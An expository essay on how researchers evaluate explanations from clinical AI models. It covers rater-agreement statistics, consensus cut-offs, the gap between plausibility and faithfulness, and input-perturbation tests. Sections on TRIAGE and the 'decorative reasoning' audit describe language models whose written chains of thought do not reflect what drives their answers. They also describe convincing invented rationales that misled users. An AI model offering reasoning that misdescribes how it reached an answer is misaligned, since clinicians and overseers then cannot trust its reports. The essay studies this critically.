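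Researchers do not always say which version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) they used. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinical experts to rate language models' answers to 15 questions that patients ask about emergency care. The experts judged the answers clear in 79% of ratings and complete in 65%. The ICC was 0.02 for completeness, 0.05 for length and −0.18 for both clarity and empathy.

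The researchers interpret the negative values as agreement below chance. An estimate can fall below zero when the questions' average ratings differ less than random noise alone would make them differ, and small negative estimates are common when the true value is zero. But with eight raters, a single-rater ICC cannot go as low as −0.18, so these are presumably averaged ICCs. If so, even the mean rating of all eight experts did not reliably show which questions had received clearer answers. The format may have contributed, because the experts gave one rating per question to three models' answers taken together, so a clear answer and a muddled one could have cancelled out.

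### Little variation or real disagreement?

A low agreement coefficient can mean that clinicians disagreed or that the statements were too similar to rank. Researchers can tell which by checking how much the ratings of each statement vary. If nearly all the ratings of a statement are 4 or 5, the clinicians agree even if the coefficient is low, whereas a mix of 1s and 5s shows that they disagree.

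*Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) tested an app that rewrites doctors' notes for patients. Fifteen reviewers, including medical writers, doctors and a pharmacist, rated the same ten explanations on five qualities. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.71, but the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were low. Lamb attributes the low ICCs to uniformly favourable ratings of the ten explanations, "rather than rater inconsistency".

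The explanations seem to have had similar average ratings, which would lower the ICCs. But individual ratings for medical accuracy ranged from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.83. If the averages hardly differed, most of that spread must have come from reviewers rating the same explanation differently. The low ICCs therefore reflect both the similar averages and disagreement among reviewers.

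The reviewers also said whether each explanation contained anything unsafe or misleading. In 131 of their 150 answers, they reported no problem, and pairs of reviewers agreed 78.1% of the time. Lamb reports an AC1 of 0.72, which it calls substantial agreement. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the same figures, is only about 0.01, because reviewers who flagged explanations at random at the same rate would have agreed 77.9% of the time. The 19 warnings were spread across nine of the ten explanations. The reviewers therefore agreed that most explanations were safe but hardly agreed on which ones were not, and someone deciding which explanations to correct needs agreement on the unsafe ones.

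In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) had two physicians rate labels instead of explanations. A language model had labelled consumers' health questions by topic, purpose and level of risk, and the physicians rated how reasonable each label was on a five-point scale. They gave identical ratings 83–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.00–0.18. The researchers attribute the low values to the kappa paradox and describe the result as genuine consensus, with disagreements only in borderline cases such as a 3 against a 4.

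The kappa paradox applies here, since the mean ratings were between 4.84 and 4.90. But the published percentages imply that the physicians were more than one point apart on 10 of 194 labels, which is more than a borderline difference. They also imply that at least one physician rated the label below 4 in 11 cases, but both did in only one. As with the two cardiologists, the physicians' high agreement came almost entirely from labels they both accepted.

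The study's design also removed much of the variation in the ratings. The researchers deliberately drew half the sample from questions that two language models had labelled differently. But the physicians used the five-point scale only for labels on which the models agreed. For disputed labels, they chose between the two models' versions, so the scale ratings left out the labels most likely to score low.

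*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* shows real disagreement more clearly. Four specialists compared two explanations for each of 50 episodes and either chose one or called a tie. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04 for reasoning in clinical concepts, 0.18 for how far a clinician could act on the explanation, and −0.06 for faithfulness. On faithfulness, one specialist called 45 ties and another called none, so they almost certainly meant different things by a tie.

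The researchers blame the low values partly on this uneven use of ties. They point out that when two specialists both chose a side on clinical concepts, they chose the same one in 68% of comparisons. However, all four specialists preferred the new method's explanations overall, by 38 to 8, 30 to 20, 30 to 3 and 36 to 9. Choosing at random in those proportions, they would have agreed in about 64% of comparisons, so leaving out the ties barely improves the agreement.

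The specialists generally preferred the new method but disagreed about which patients it gave better explanations for. Their ratings support the claim that these specialists prefer the method on average, and the researchers sensibly treat the overall preferences as their main result. The ratings would not justify relying on one specialist to choose the better explanation for a particular patient.

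Part of the shared preference may also have had little to do with the model's reasoning. The new method's explanations drew on short clinical labels that a language model had written for patterns in the data. The researchers had another language model compare the explanations with and without these labels. It preferred the new method by 33 to 15 with the labels, but the result was 24 to 23 without them.

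The same four clinicians rated 30 of these labels from 1 to 5. Their mean ratings were similar (4.07 to 4.40), but quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.47. One clinician gave five labels a 2 ("partially related but misleading"), while another gave nothing below 3. The clinicians often objected that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock due to a failing heart), when the data could not rule out other kinds of shock. The researchers could investigate this medical disagreement, which the mean ratings alone would not have shown.

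Collecting more ratings from the same few clinicians does not remove such disagreements. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians rated health summaries that a language model had written from people's wearable-device data. Each clinician rated three versions of the summary for each of 31 people on five items, including whether the summary was justifiable. The resulting 1,860 ratings (4 × 31 × 3 × 5) reflect the opinions of only four clinicians.

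The clinicians gave higher ratings when the language model had received health predictions from a specialised model as well as basic device data. Replacing those predictions with the person's actual diagnoses and test results did not significantly change the ratings (p = 0.396). Narayanswamy and colleagues conclude that the predictions are comparable to the real results for this purpose. They may be right, but noisy ratings can also produce a non-significant result. A claim of no difference is much stronger if the researchers also show that the clinicians rated consistently and report how large a difference the data can rule out.

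Researchers can avoid having too little variation by including foils. Suppose the clinicians in the "similar statements" row of the ICC table rate equal numbers of genuine statements, averaging 4.2, and foils, averaging 1.8. The gap adds 1.2² = 1.44 to the variance between statements, so the single-rater ICC rises from 0.10 to 1.54 / (1.54 + 0.9) = 0.63. This increase comes entirely from the clinicians rating genuine statements higher than foils. Their agreement about the genuine statements is as low as before, so researchers should report that agreement separately.

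### Agreement on a false statement

All these coefficients compare raters with each other, so a high value does not show that the raters are right. Rajkomar and colleagues asked physicians because two language models could agree on a wrong label, but two physicians could also do so.

Clinicians are particularly likely to share mistakes because they learn from the same textbooks, guidelines and teachers. For years, they were taught that beta blockers, which slow the heart and weaken its contractions, were dangerous in heart failure. Large trials in the 1990s found that several of these drugs reduce deaths. If a researcher in 1985 had asked 20 cardiologists to rate the statement "A beta blocker would raise this patient's risk of dying", most would probably have rated it highly. Agreement would have been excellent, even though the statement was false for many patients.

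The 20 cardiologists would not have been giving 20 independent opinions. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, the average of n raters is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 20 raters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 / 10.5 = 1.9. Doubling the panel to 40 raises it only to 1.95. Recruiting clinicians from other specialties or countries may help more, if they learned different things. To find out whether the statement is true, though, the researcher needs data from patients.

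Low agreement is more informative about truth than high agreement. If half the cardiologists accept a statement and half reject it, then half of them are wrong, provided they all read it the same way.

### Means, medians and split panels

Most of the studies above summarise ratings with a mean, which can hide a split. Suppose nine cardiologists rate two statements for plausibility on a scale from 1 to 9:

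- Statement A: 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9
- Statement B: 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6

Statements A and B both have a mean of 5.8, but a third of the panel firmly rejects A, while nobody feels strongly about B. The medians are 7 for A and 6 for B, so the disputed statement looks better. The median has the advantage of using only the order of the answers, but it can hide a minority just as easily as the mean can.

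With panels this small, the researcher can simply report how many clinicians chose each answer. An ordinal model, like the one described for positive and negated statements, is useful when clinicians have rated different sets of statements. But it needs far more data, and its estimate of a statement's support can hide a split among the clinicians, just as a mean does.

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method has an explicit rule for split panels. Researchers developed the method to decide which patients should have a medical procedure, but it would also work for explanation statements. A panel, usually of nine experts, rates each item from 1 to 9. The experts rate alone, meet to discuss the results, and then rate again. A panel of nine disagrees if at least three experts choose 1–3 and at least three choose 7–9, and the item then counts as uncertain. If the panel does not disagree, the item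 counts as appropriate if the median is at least 7, inappropriate if it is at most 3, and uncertain otherwise.

Under this rule, statements A and B are both uncertain, A because the panel disagreed and B because of its median. The researcher should report the reason for each, because they need different follow-up. For A, she needs to find out why the panel disagreed.

The discussion between rating rounds may help the researcher understand why clinicians changed their ratings. Three cardiologists might reject "low sodium raises his risk" in the first round because they read it as a claim about cause, then accept it once everyone reads it as a claim about death rates. They might also give in to a senior colleague. Agreement would rise in either case, so the researcher should publish the ratings from both rounds and record the reasons clinicians gave for changing their minds.

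### Cut-offs and consensus rules

Researchers often want to sort statements into plausible and implausible, which requires a cut-off. Brankovic and colleagues say the cut-off should depend on the purpose of the explanation. A developer looking for faults might investigate any statement that two clinicians reject. A hospital deciding what to show on a ward might require nearly all clinicians to accept a statement.

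A simple majority is a poor rule for safety. In Lamb's study, the explanation with the most warnings was written for a carer and gave a reassuring account of falls caused by a drop in blood pressure on standing. Five of the 15 reviewers flagged it, so it would pass under a majority rule, as would the other nine explanations. Yet those five may well have noticed something the other ten overlooked.

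The researcher should also work out how easily a statement could pass by chance. For example, the cardiomyopathy study set its cut-off at half the experts. With that cut-off, 13 people tossing coins would pass about half the statements.

The content validity index has a stricter cut-off. Questionnaire designers use it to check whether items suit their subject, and researchers can apply it to explanation statements. Experts rate each item's relevance on a four-point scale, and the index is the share who choose one of the top two points. A common standard for panels of six or more is 0.78, so at least five of six experts have to accept an item. This protects fairly well against random answers, which would pass an item only 11% of the time. It protects poorly against acquiescence, because an item would pass 66% of the time if each expert had an 80% chance of accepting it whatever its content.

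The index for a whole questionnaire has two versions, which can give very different results. One averages the items' indices, and the other is the share of items that every expert accepted. If five of six experts accept each of ten items, the first version gives 0.83 and the second gives 0.

A two-of-three rule is common when experts are scarce. *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* uses one and reports 82% agreement. The rule exaggerates whichever answer is more common. If each specialist independently accepts a factor with probability p, at least two of three accept it with probability 3p² − 2p³. An acceptance rate of 73% per specialist then becomes 82% for the panel, and a rate of 30% becomes 22%. The researcher should therefore report each specialist's acceptance rate as well.

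Under this rule, the other raters can also outvote the one who knows most about a factor. The three specialists in that study covered obstetrics, endocrinology and metabolic risk in pregnancy. If the endocrinologist alone rejected a claim about a hormone test, the factor would still count as plausible.

It is unclear what the 82% measures, because the paper gives three different accounts of it. In one, the two-of-three rule was applied to every patient in the test set. In another, five medical professionals reviewed 300 randomly selected cases. A third defines agreement as the overlap between the model's factors and those that clinicians had identified. It would be surprising if all three measurements came out at 82%.

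### Separate scores or one total

The last step is often to combine several qualities into one score, although CLIX-M, the reporting checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, advises against this. Its 14 items cover an explanation's purpose, its clinical qualities, its technical soundness and what it shows about the model. Clinicians rate three clinical qualities on four-point scales: relevance to the task, coherence with clinical reasoning, and actionability, which is how far the explanation helps someone decide what to do. The researchers say that because these qualities are distinct, a total is meaningful only as an overall impression of usability.

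The explanation for the man with heart failure shows why. A cardiologist might rate two of its lines like this:

| Line | Relevance | Coherence | Actionability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 78 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Sodium 129 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The totals for age and sodium are equal, but the cardiologist can look for the cause of the patient's low sodium and can't change his age. Age scores higher if the researcher is measuring whether the lines fit medical knowledge, and sodium scores higher if she is measuring whether they would help on a ward round.

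The scales also do not match. The relevance and coherence scales each have two negative and two positive options, for example "very irrelevant", "irrelevant", "relevant" and "very relevant". The actionability scale runs from "not actionable" through "slightly actionable" and "actionable" to "highly actionable", so only its lowest option is clearly negative. A score of 2 means "irrelevant" on one scale and "slightly actionable" on another, but adding the scores treats the two as equal.

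Brankovic and colleagues recommend showing clinicians mainly the variables that are both highly relevant and actionable. Length of stay is their example of a variable that is relevant but not actionable. Patients who have been in hospital a long time are more likely to deteriorate, but a doctor cannot shorten the time they have already spent there. Such a variable can remain in the model, and the display can include it as background if that helps. Developers can apply this recommendation directly when relevance and actionability are scored separately, whereas in a total score, high relevance could make up for having no practical use.

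## When a plausible explanation misdescribes the model

Agreement coefficients and summary scores come entirely from clinicians' answers. A researcher could replace the model, keep the explanations, and get the same scores.

Two models could both give the man with heart failure a 15% risk of dying, one by relying on his low sodium and the other by relying on the block of record numbers that the training hospital once gave to hospice patients. If the sentence "His low sodium raises his risk" accompanies both predictions, the cardiologist has the same information each time and no reason to rate it differently, even though it is faithful only to the first model. More experience or closer reading would not help her, because the models differ only in a computation she cannot see.

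A clinician can sometimes show that an explanation is unfaithful. An explanation that cites a blood test the model never receives must be wrong about the model, and explanations for different patients may contradict each other. But an explanation can pass these checks and still be unfaithful.

People may also miss such clues. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 lay participants to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI, but the researchers had made them up so that half were wrong. Half the participants also saw "bogus explanations", which ChatGPT had written around a random line from each song's lyrics. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist's name,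 the country and the lyrics.

Of the 23 people who answered a question about plausibility, 16 found the explanations plausible, six of them with reservations, and two called them implausible. Nobody pointed out the impossible details. One person noticed that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted each other, which someone who saw only one could not have noticed. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants switched to the AI's answer. The study included no clinicians. It also included no genuine explanations, so it does not show whether people can tell real explanations from invented ones.

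### The argument over plausibility as a criterion

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

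Jin and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. They expect that using it this way would produce more misleading explanations, undermine users' autonomy, and make it harder for a person and a model to do better together than either does alone. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong predictions, a clinician cannot use them to decide which predictions to overrule.

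The less faithful of two explanation methods can receive the higher clinician ratings. Suppose a model reasons sensibly about 80 patients in 100 and relies on an administrative code for the other 20. A faithful explanation method reports the code, and clinicians rate those 20 explanations 1 and the other 80 explanations 4.5, for an average of 3.8. Another method produces a textbook rationale for every patient and averages 4.5. A developer who chooses by average rating would pick the second method, which hides the model's reliance on the code.

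*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects to computed plausibility scores as well, because they compare an explanation with knowledge that is independent of the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites a warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy instead of the explanation's faithfulness. An accurate model is more likely to rely on sensible features, so almost any method of explaining it can look good.

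Others defend plausibility as one criterion among several. *Unifying VXAI* includes it because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. A list of a neural network's millions of internal numbers would be faithful but useless to a cardiologist. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users, but recommends designing explanations to be both plausible and faithful. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a rubric for judging written explanations, lets raters mark down a justification whose evidence they find implausible.

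Clinicians' objections can also reveal errors. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites the view that an unreasonable explanation may point to a fault in the model or in the method that produced it. A rating cannot show which. If the developer knows that the method is faithful, the 20 low ratings in the example are the most useful result of the survey, because they lead her to the administrative code. If she doesn't know, she may spend weeks looking for a fault in a model that was working properly.

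These replies are good reasons to ask clinicians what they think of an explanation, but they do not justify choosing an explanation method by its average rating before testing whether its explanations are faithful to the model.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

The usual test is to change the model's inputs and run it again. According to the explanation for the man with heart failure, his sodium of 129 raised the prediction by six percentage points. The researcher changes only his sodium, to the average of 138, and reruns the model. A fall in the prediction from 15% to about 9% supports the explanation, while no change casts doubt on it. She also changes a feature that the explanation doesn't mention, such as his potassium, to check that the model isn't equally sensitive to everything. She repeats this for many patients.

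The test can fail when two features carry the same information. Suppose a model predicts 15% if a patient has low sodium, poor kidney function or both, and 8% otherwise. The man has both. Correcting only his sodium or only his kidney function leaves the prediction at 15%, so each feature looks irrelevant, although together they account for seven percentage points. The researcher would find this only by changing both at once, and a model with 50 features has 1,225 possible pairs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false for this model.

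Even a clear result supports only part of a written rationale. "His low sodium suggests advanced disease" names a feature and explains why it matters. Changing the sodium tests whether the model uses the feature, but the prediction would fall in the same way if the model had learned only that low sodium and death often occur together. This is one reason to follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

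Clinicians can help test faithfulness by predicting the model's behaviour instead of rating its explanation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach, called counterfactual simulatability. A cardiologist could read the rationale, predict how the model's risk estimate would change if the man's sodium were normal, and compare her prediction with the model's output. She might predict correctly from medical knowledge alone, so the researcher also needs a group of clinicians who make the same predictions without seeing the rationale.

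### TRIAGE: the best-rated rationales and the best predictions

In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) combined clinician ratings with an input test. They trained a small language model, also called TRIAGE, to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care measurements. The model writes a rationale for survival and another for death, then a single digit, 0 for survival or 1 for death. The predicted risk is the probability the model assigns to the 1.

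Two clinicians rated four explanations for each of 30 patients on consistency with the prediction, medical correctness and helpfulness. The table gives the average of the three ratings and each model's AUPRC, which measures how well its predictions pick out the patients who died. Random guessing would score about 14 on this dataset, and a perfect model 100.

| Explanation | How the model predicted | Mean rating (1–5) | AUPRC |
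|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, with no special training | Stated a probability after its reasoning | 4.68 | 49.3 |
| TRIAGE | Probability of the digit after both rationales | 4.48 | 59.0 |
| One-sided version of TRIAGE | Share of ten responses that predicted death | 4.23 | 43.1 |
| Attributions turned into text | A separate neural network, STraTS | 3.07 | 57.4 |

The clinicians rated GPT-5.1's rationales highest, although its predictions were clearly worse than those of TRIAGE and STraTS. STraTS predicted almost as well as TRIAGE, but the text explaining it was rated lowest by a wide margin. Anyone who chose a model by these ratings would have chosen one of the weaker predictors.

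GPT-5.1's lead over TRIAGE is uncertain, though the low rating of the attributions is much more secure. The lead was only 0.20 points and came from one of the two clinicians. On medical correctness, the single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.11, partly because one clinician gave most rationales the top mark. Helpfulness was also hard to judge because the rubric defined it as support for the correct prediction, and the clinicians did not know which patients had died.

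None of the three criteria measured faithfulness. "Consistency" came closest, but it meant only that the text did not contradict the prediction. The four explanations were also connected to their predictions in very different ways.

The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive a network's output is to each measurement as the input moves from a reference to the patient's values. The text with the lowest ratings was therefore the only one that came from a calculation on the model. For one patient who died, it counted a very high white cell count and a very high urea level as favourable signs, which is medically wrong. STraTS may have learned an unusual pattern from its training data, or Integrated Gradients may have misrepresented how the model used those measurements, and the clinicians' ratings cannot show which.

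GPT-5.1 reasoned about the record and then stated a number, but Jang and colleagues did not test whether the number depended on the written reasoning. In TRIAGE, the rationales come before the digit and can influence it. However, TRIAGE learned to write them from examples by GPT-5.1, which was told to assume one outcome and list only the evidence for it. TRIAGE therefore writes rationales for both outcomes, whatever it predicts.

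This format shows clinicians the evidence on each side but not how the model weighed it. Jang and colleagues left out any summary between the rationales and the digit, because models that first wrote out a verdict gave risks close to 0% or 100%. They suggest that clinicians found the format helpful because it shows why the opposing findings were outweighed, but it doesn't quite show that.

### What the input test showed about TRIAGE

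For 1,000 patients, the researchers chose varying numbers of sentences from the rationale for the predicted outcome, had GPT-5.1 find the measurements behind them, and erased those measurements. As a control, they erased the same number of measurements at random, which hardly affected the predictions. Erasing the cited measurements changed the predictions more as the number of sentences increased. When the researchers included every sentence, agreement with the original predictions fell below chance.

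The researchers also erased the evidence for half the sentences in TRIAGE's rationales, then had TRIAGE write new ones. GPT-5.1 rated how completely each original sentence had disappeared, from 1 (fully kept) to 5 (gone). Sentences whose evidence had been erased averaged 4.63, and the others averaged 1.86. This shows that the rationales depend on the patient's data, unlike a standard text about intensive care.

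The test supports the claim that TRIAGE's predictions depend on the evidence its rationales cite, but it provides less support for the claim that the rationales describe the model's reasoning. Suppose an intensive-care doctor who had never seen TRIAGE listed every sign that a patient would survive. If the researchers erased those measurements, mostly bad signs would remain, and any reasonable model would probably predict a higher risk of death. The doctor's list could therefore pass the test, even though it describes her reasoning rather than the model's.

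The control was also rather weak. When a sentence described a trend or a general level, such as stable blood pressure, the researchers erased the whole series of measurements. The control erased the same number of measurements, but chose them at random from all the series. Patients had about 400 measurements on average, so randomly erasing 100 would leave roughly three-quarters of each series, and the trends would still be visible. A fairer control would have erased whole series that the rationale did not mention.

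Jang and colleagues also give an example of how little a convincing rationale may explain. They had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, reason about the same patient ten times. One response predicted death and cited her long time on a ventilator, low albumin and falling platelets. Another predicted survival and cited her falling need for oxygen, normal kidney function and slowing heart rate. Both rationales are coherent, and a clinician who saw only one might well accept it.

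Either rationale could still be faithful in a limited sense. In a separate test on 3,228 patients, gpt-oss-120b never gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.9998 once it had written its reasoning, so the text had practically settled the answer. But neither rationale explains why the model wrote that one instead of the other. Chance is part of the reason, because language models choose their words partly at random.

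### The perturbation audit

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran a much larger set of tests on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They gave 14 models multiple-choice medical questions, then either edited the question and had the model start again or edited the chain and had the model continue from there.

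In one example, the researchers changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. The model's new chain still discussed acute mountain sickness, and its answer was still acetazolamide. Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, turned "reports" into "does not report", or swapped "mild" and "severe". The table shows the results of 10,615 such edits with the 11 models whose chains the researchers could examine.

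| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main measure of how far the chain is disconnected from the question. When they had a language model judge the chains' meaning instead of searching for the changed words, the figure was 74.3%. But many of these cases may be harmless. A good doctor asked which nerve supplies a muscle would not mention that the patient is now 75 instead of 40, and her answer would stay the same.

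The 16.6% is stronger evidence of unfaithful chains. These models were set to choose the most likely word every time, so the same question should produce the same answer, and a changed answer must come from the edit. In these cases the chain did not mention the edit, so a clinician reading it would not learn that the patient's age or sex had changed the answer. About half of the cases came from two models, Meditron-7B and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

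Editing the reasoning chain had almost no effect on accuracy, which changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models. The researchers cut chains short, deleted steps, changed numbers, reordered steps and inserted irrelevant remarks. Asking the nine general and medical open models to reason step by step gave no overall advantage over asking for the answer directly.

Cutting the chain short changed 30% of Mistral-7B's answers and 11% of Gemma-2-9B's, but accuracy stayed about the same because roughly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Replacing words with synonyms, such as "therefore" with "hence", changed 23% of Mistral-7B's answers. The chain's wording therefore affects Mistral-7B's answers, but not in the way a reader would expect from its medical content.

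Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that they do not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker claim than "unfaithful", which would also require the chains to misdescribe what does drive it. Even "decorative" is too strong for a model like Mistral-7B. The percentages may not apply to larger or newer models, because the open models are small and the study did not store the chains of the three commercial ones.

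Two clinicians judged whether the edits had changed the correct answer in 197 of the edited questions. They did not rate the chains. For 98.5% of the questions, neither clinician thought the answer had clearly changed, but that figure includes questions they found ambiguous. Both were sure the answer was the same in only 60.4%. One clinician considered 55% of the edited questions fully valid and the other 37%, so flaws in the questions may explain some of the models' odd behaviour.

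The clinicians also reviewed 75 cases in which a model had changed its answer after an edit. One judged 17% of the changes harmful and the other 33%, and both judged the same ten changes (13%) harmful. These judgments show that some of the changes could matter to patients. The evidence that the chains were disconnected from the questions comes from the edits, not from the clinicians.

### Different attributions for the same patient

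Attribution methods calculate their explanations from the model instead of generating text that could be convincing but invented. However, different methods often give different explanations, and a clinician may find each of them reasonable.

Some of the researchers who later wrote the CLIX-M checklist compared such methods on data from Australian hospitals in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023). Their models predicted whether a ward patient would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, and whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They applied SHAP to a set of decision trees and to a neural network. They also applied Deep Taylor Decomposition to the network, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the inputs.

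| Features compared for each patient | All methods agreed: deterioration | All methods agreed: readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature | 84% | 55% |
| Top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| Top three, in any order | under 3% | not reported |

An explanation that lists three features would therefore almost always have looked different with another model or method. Explanations of different models can disagree and still be correct, because the decision trees may have relied on blood pressure where the network relied on oxygen. Two methods applied to the same model can also both be right if they answer different questions, as SHAP and the simpler method did when they gave different numbers for the man's sodium. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that at least some explanations are incorrect.

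The overall rankings show why clinicians would struggle to choose between the explanations. In *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023), SHAP's most important features for deterioration were length of stay, oxygen saturation and systolic blood pressure. Deep Taylor Decomposition ranked level of consciousness first, followed by oxygen flow rate and the number of recorded events. Experienced clinicians would recognise all six as relevant to a deteriorating patient. The paper describes the match with clinical knowledge as "reasonable but inconsistent". These rankings cover groups of patients, and no panel of clinicians rated them in the study.

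The hospital's system had recorded which vital sign set off each deterioration alert, so the researchers also had an approximate answer key for those explanations. Among correct predictions, the explanation's top feature matched the recorded trigger in 48% of cases for SHAP with the decision trees, 69% for SHAP with the network, and 73% for Deep Taylor Decomposition with the network. When the researchers excluded cases whose top feature was administrative, such as length of stay, all three figures rose to 75–80%.

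This comparison usefully tests whether an explanation anticipated the patient's problem, but not whether it was faithful to the model. If a model predicted an alert mainly because the patient had been in hospital for three weeks, "length of stay" is the faithful explanation, even if low blood pressure later set off the alert. Leaving out the administrative cases removed 37% of the decision-tree explanations, some of which may have been entirely accurate about the model.

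### Measuring faithfulness and plausibility separately

*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* measures faithfulness and plausibility separately. DR-CAML, a neural network with over six million parameters, assigns medical codes to discharge summaries. The researchers trained a simpler proxy model to copy its outputs. For each of the 8,922 codes, the proxy gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the summary. The researchers then used these weights to explain DR-CAML's predictions.

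The researchers measured faithfulness by how closely the proxy's outputs matched DR-CAML's on summaries neither model had seen in training. The correlation was 0.79, compared with −0.20 for a similar simple model trained on the true codes. The proxy was very good at ranking which codes DR-CAML would assign but much worse at reproducing its yes-or-no decisions, although the researchers attribute part of that gap to the scale of the proxy's outputs.

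Comparing a proxy's outputs with the model's can show that the proxy is unfaithful but cannot prove that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on the assumption that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. DR-CAML reads short sequences of words, so it could learn that "no evidence of pneumonia" counts against pneumonia. The proxy gives "pneumonia" the same weight wherever it appears. If the rest of the summary makes the answer obvious, both models may reach the same decision for different reasons.

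The researchers measured plausibility with a classifier instead of collecting new ratings. They trained it on the clinician's labels from the earlier snippet study to predict how the clinician would have rated new snippets. The classifier labeled 65 of the proxy's 99 snippets as informative, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's.

The classifier was a poor substitute for the clinician. It was right 67% of the time on snippets it had not seen, and 61% when the researchers held out every snippet from the same summary. Always predicting "not informative" would have been right about 58% of the time, since the clinician marked 42% of the snippets as informative. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges for the proxy (39 to 59) and DR-CAML (34 to 52) overlapped considerably. They acknowledge that showing that the method is reliably plausible and faithful would require new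 ratings or other existing data.

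## When experts reject a correct explanation

A low rating can mislead a researcher as easily as a high one. Clinicians may reject a statement that describes the model accurately, or one that is true of patients but new to medicine.

### Plausibility and the knowledge of the day

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. One was biological plausibility. Hill thought it helpful but wrote that "this is a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day.

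One example comes from a 19th-century essay on the fallacies of statistics. To illustrate an absurd inference, the essayist imagined a ship's passenger who caught typhus and blamed it on the vermin infesting the sick. Body lice do in fact spread typhus. If a researcher of the time had asked 20 doctors to rate the plausibility of "Lice raise the risk of typhus", they might well have agreed closely on a 1.

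Hill listed coherence separately from plausibility, meaning that a causal interpretation should not seriously conflict with the generally known facts about a disease. The distinction matters for ratings because a clinician may rate a statement 1 when she knows of no mechanism for it or when it contradicts something well established. The second objection is much stronger, but the two look the same on a five-point scale. A researcher can separate them by adding a follow-up question with the options "I know of no reason for this" and "This contradicts what I know".

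Hearing a mechanism may change the clinician's mind, but that is weak evidence too. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* cites the point that a predicted relationship is much more convincing than one explained afterwards, because a plausible explanation is often easy to find once you have seen the association.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a surprising but accurate explanation. A project in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. The explanation was faithful because the rule was part of the model.

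The researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the scientific society AAAS, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital or even intensive care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

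Invented figures show how good care can reverse the apparent effect of asthma.

| | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 80% | 6% | 20% | 8.8% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients given the same kind of care, but less often overall because most of them get intensive care. A model that receives the history of asthma but not the treatment learns to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. If a hospital then used the model to send patients with asthma home, those patients would lose the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

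"A history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" therefore correctly describes the death rates in these records, but it is false as a claim about what asthma does. A doctor who reads it as a claim about asthma's effect is right to mark it "disagree". That objection was useful here because the researchers took it as a reason to examine the model. If they had counted it against the explanation, they might have switched to an explanation that left asthma out, and the model would have gone on underestimating these patients' need for care.

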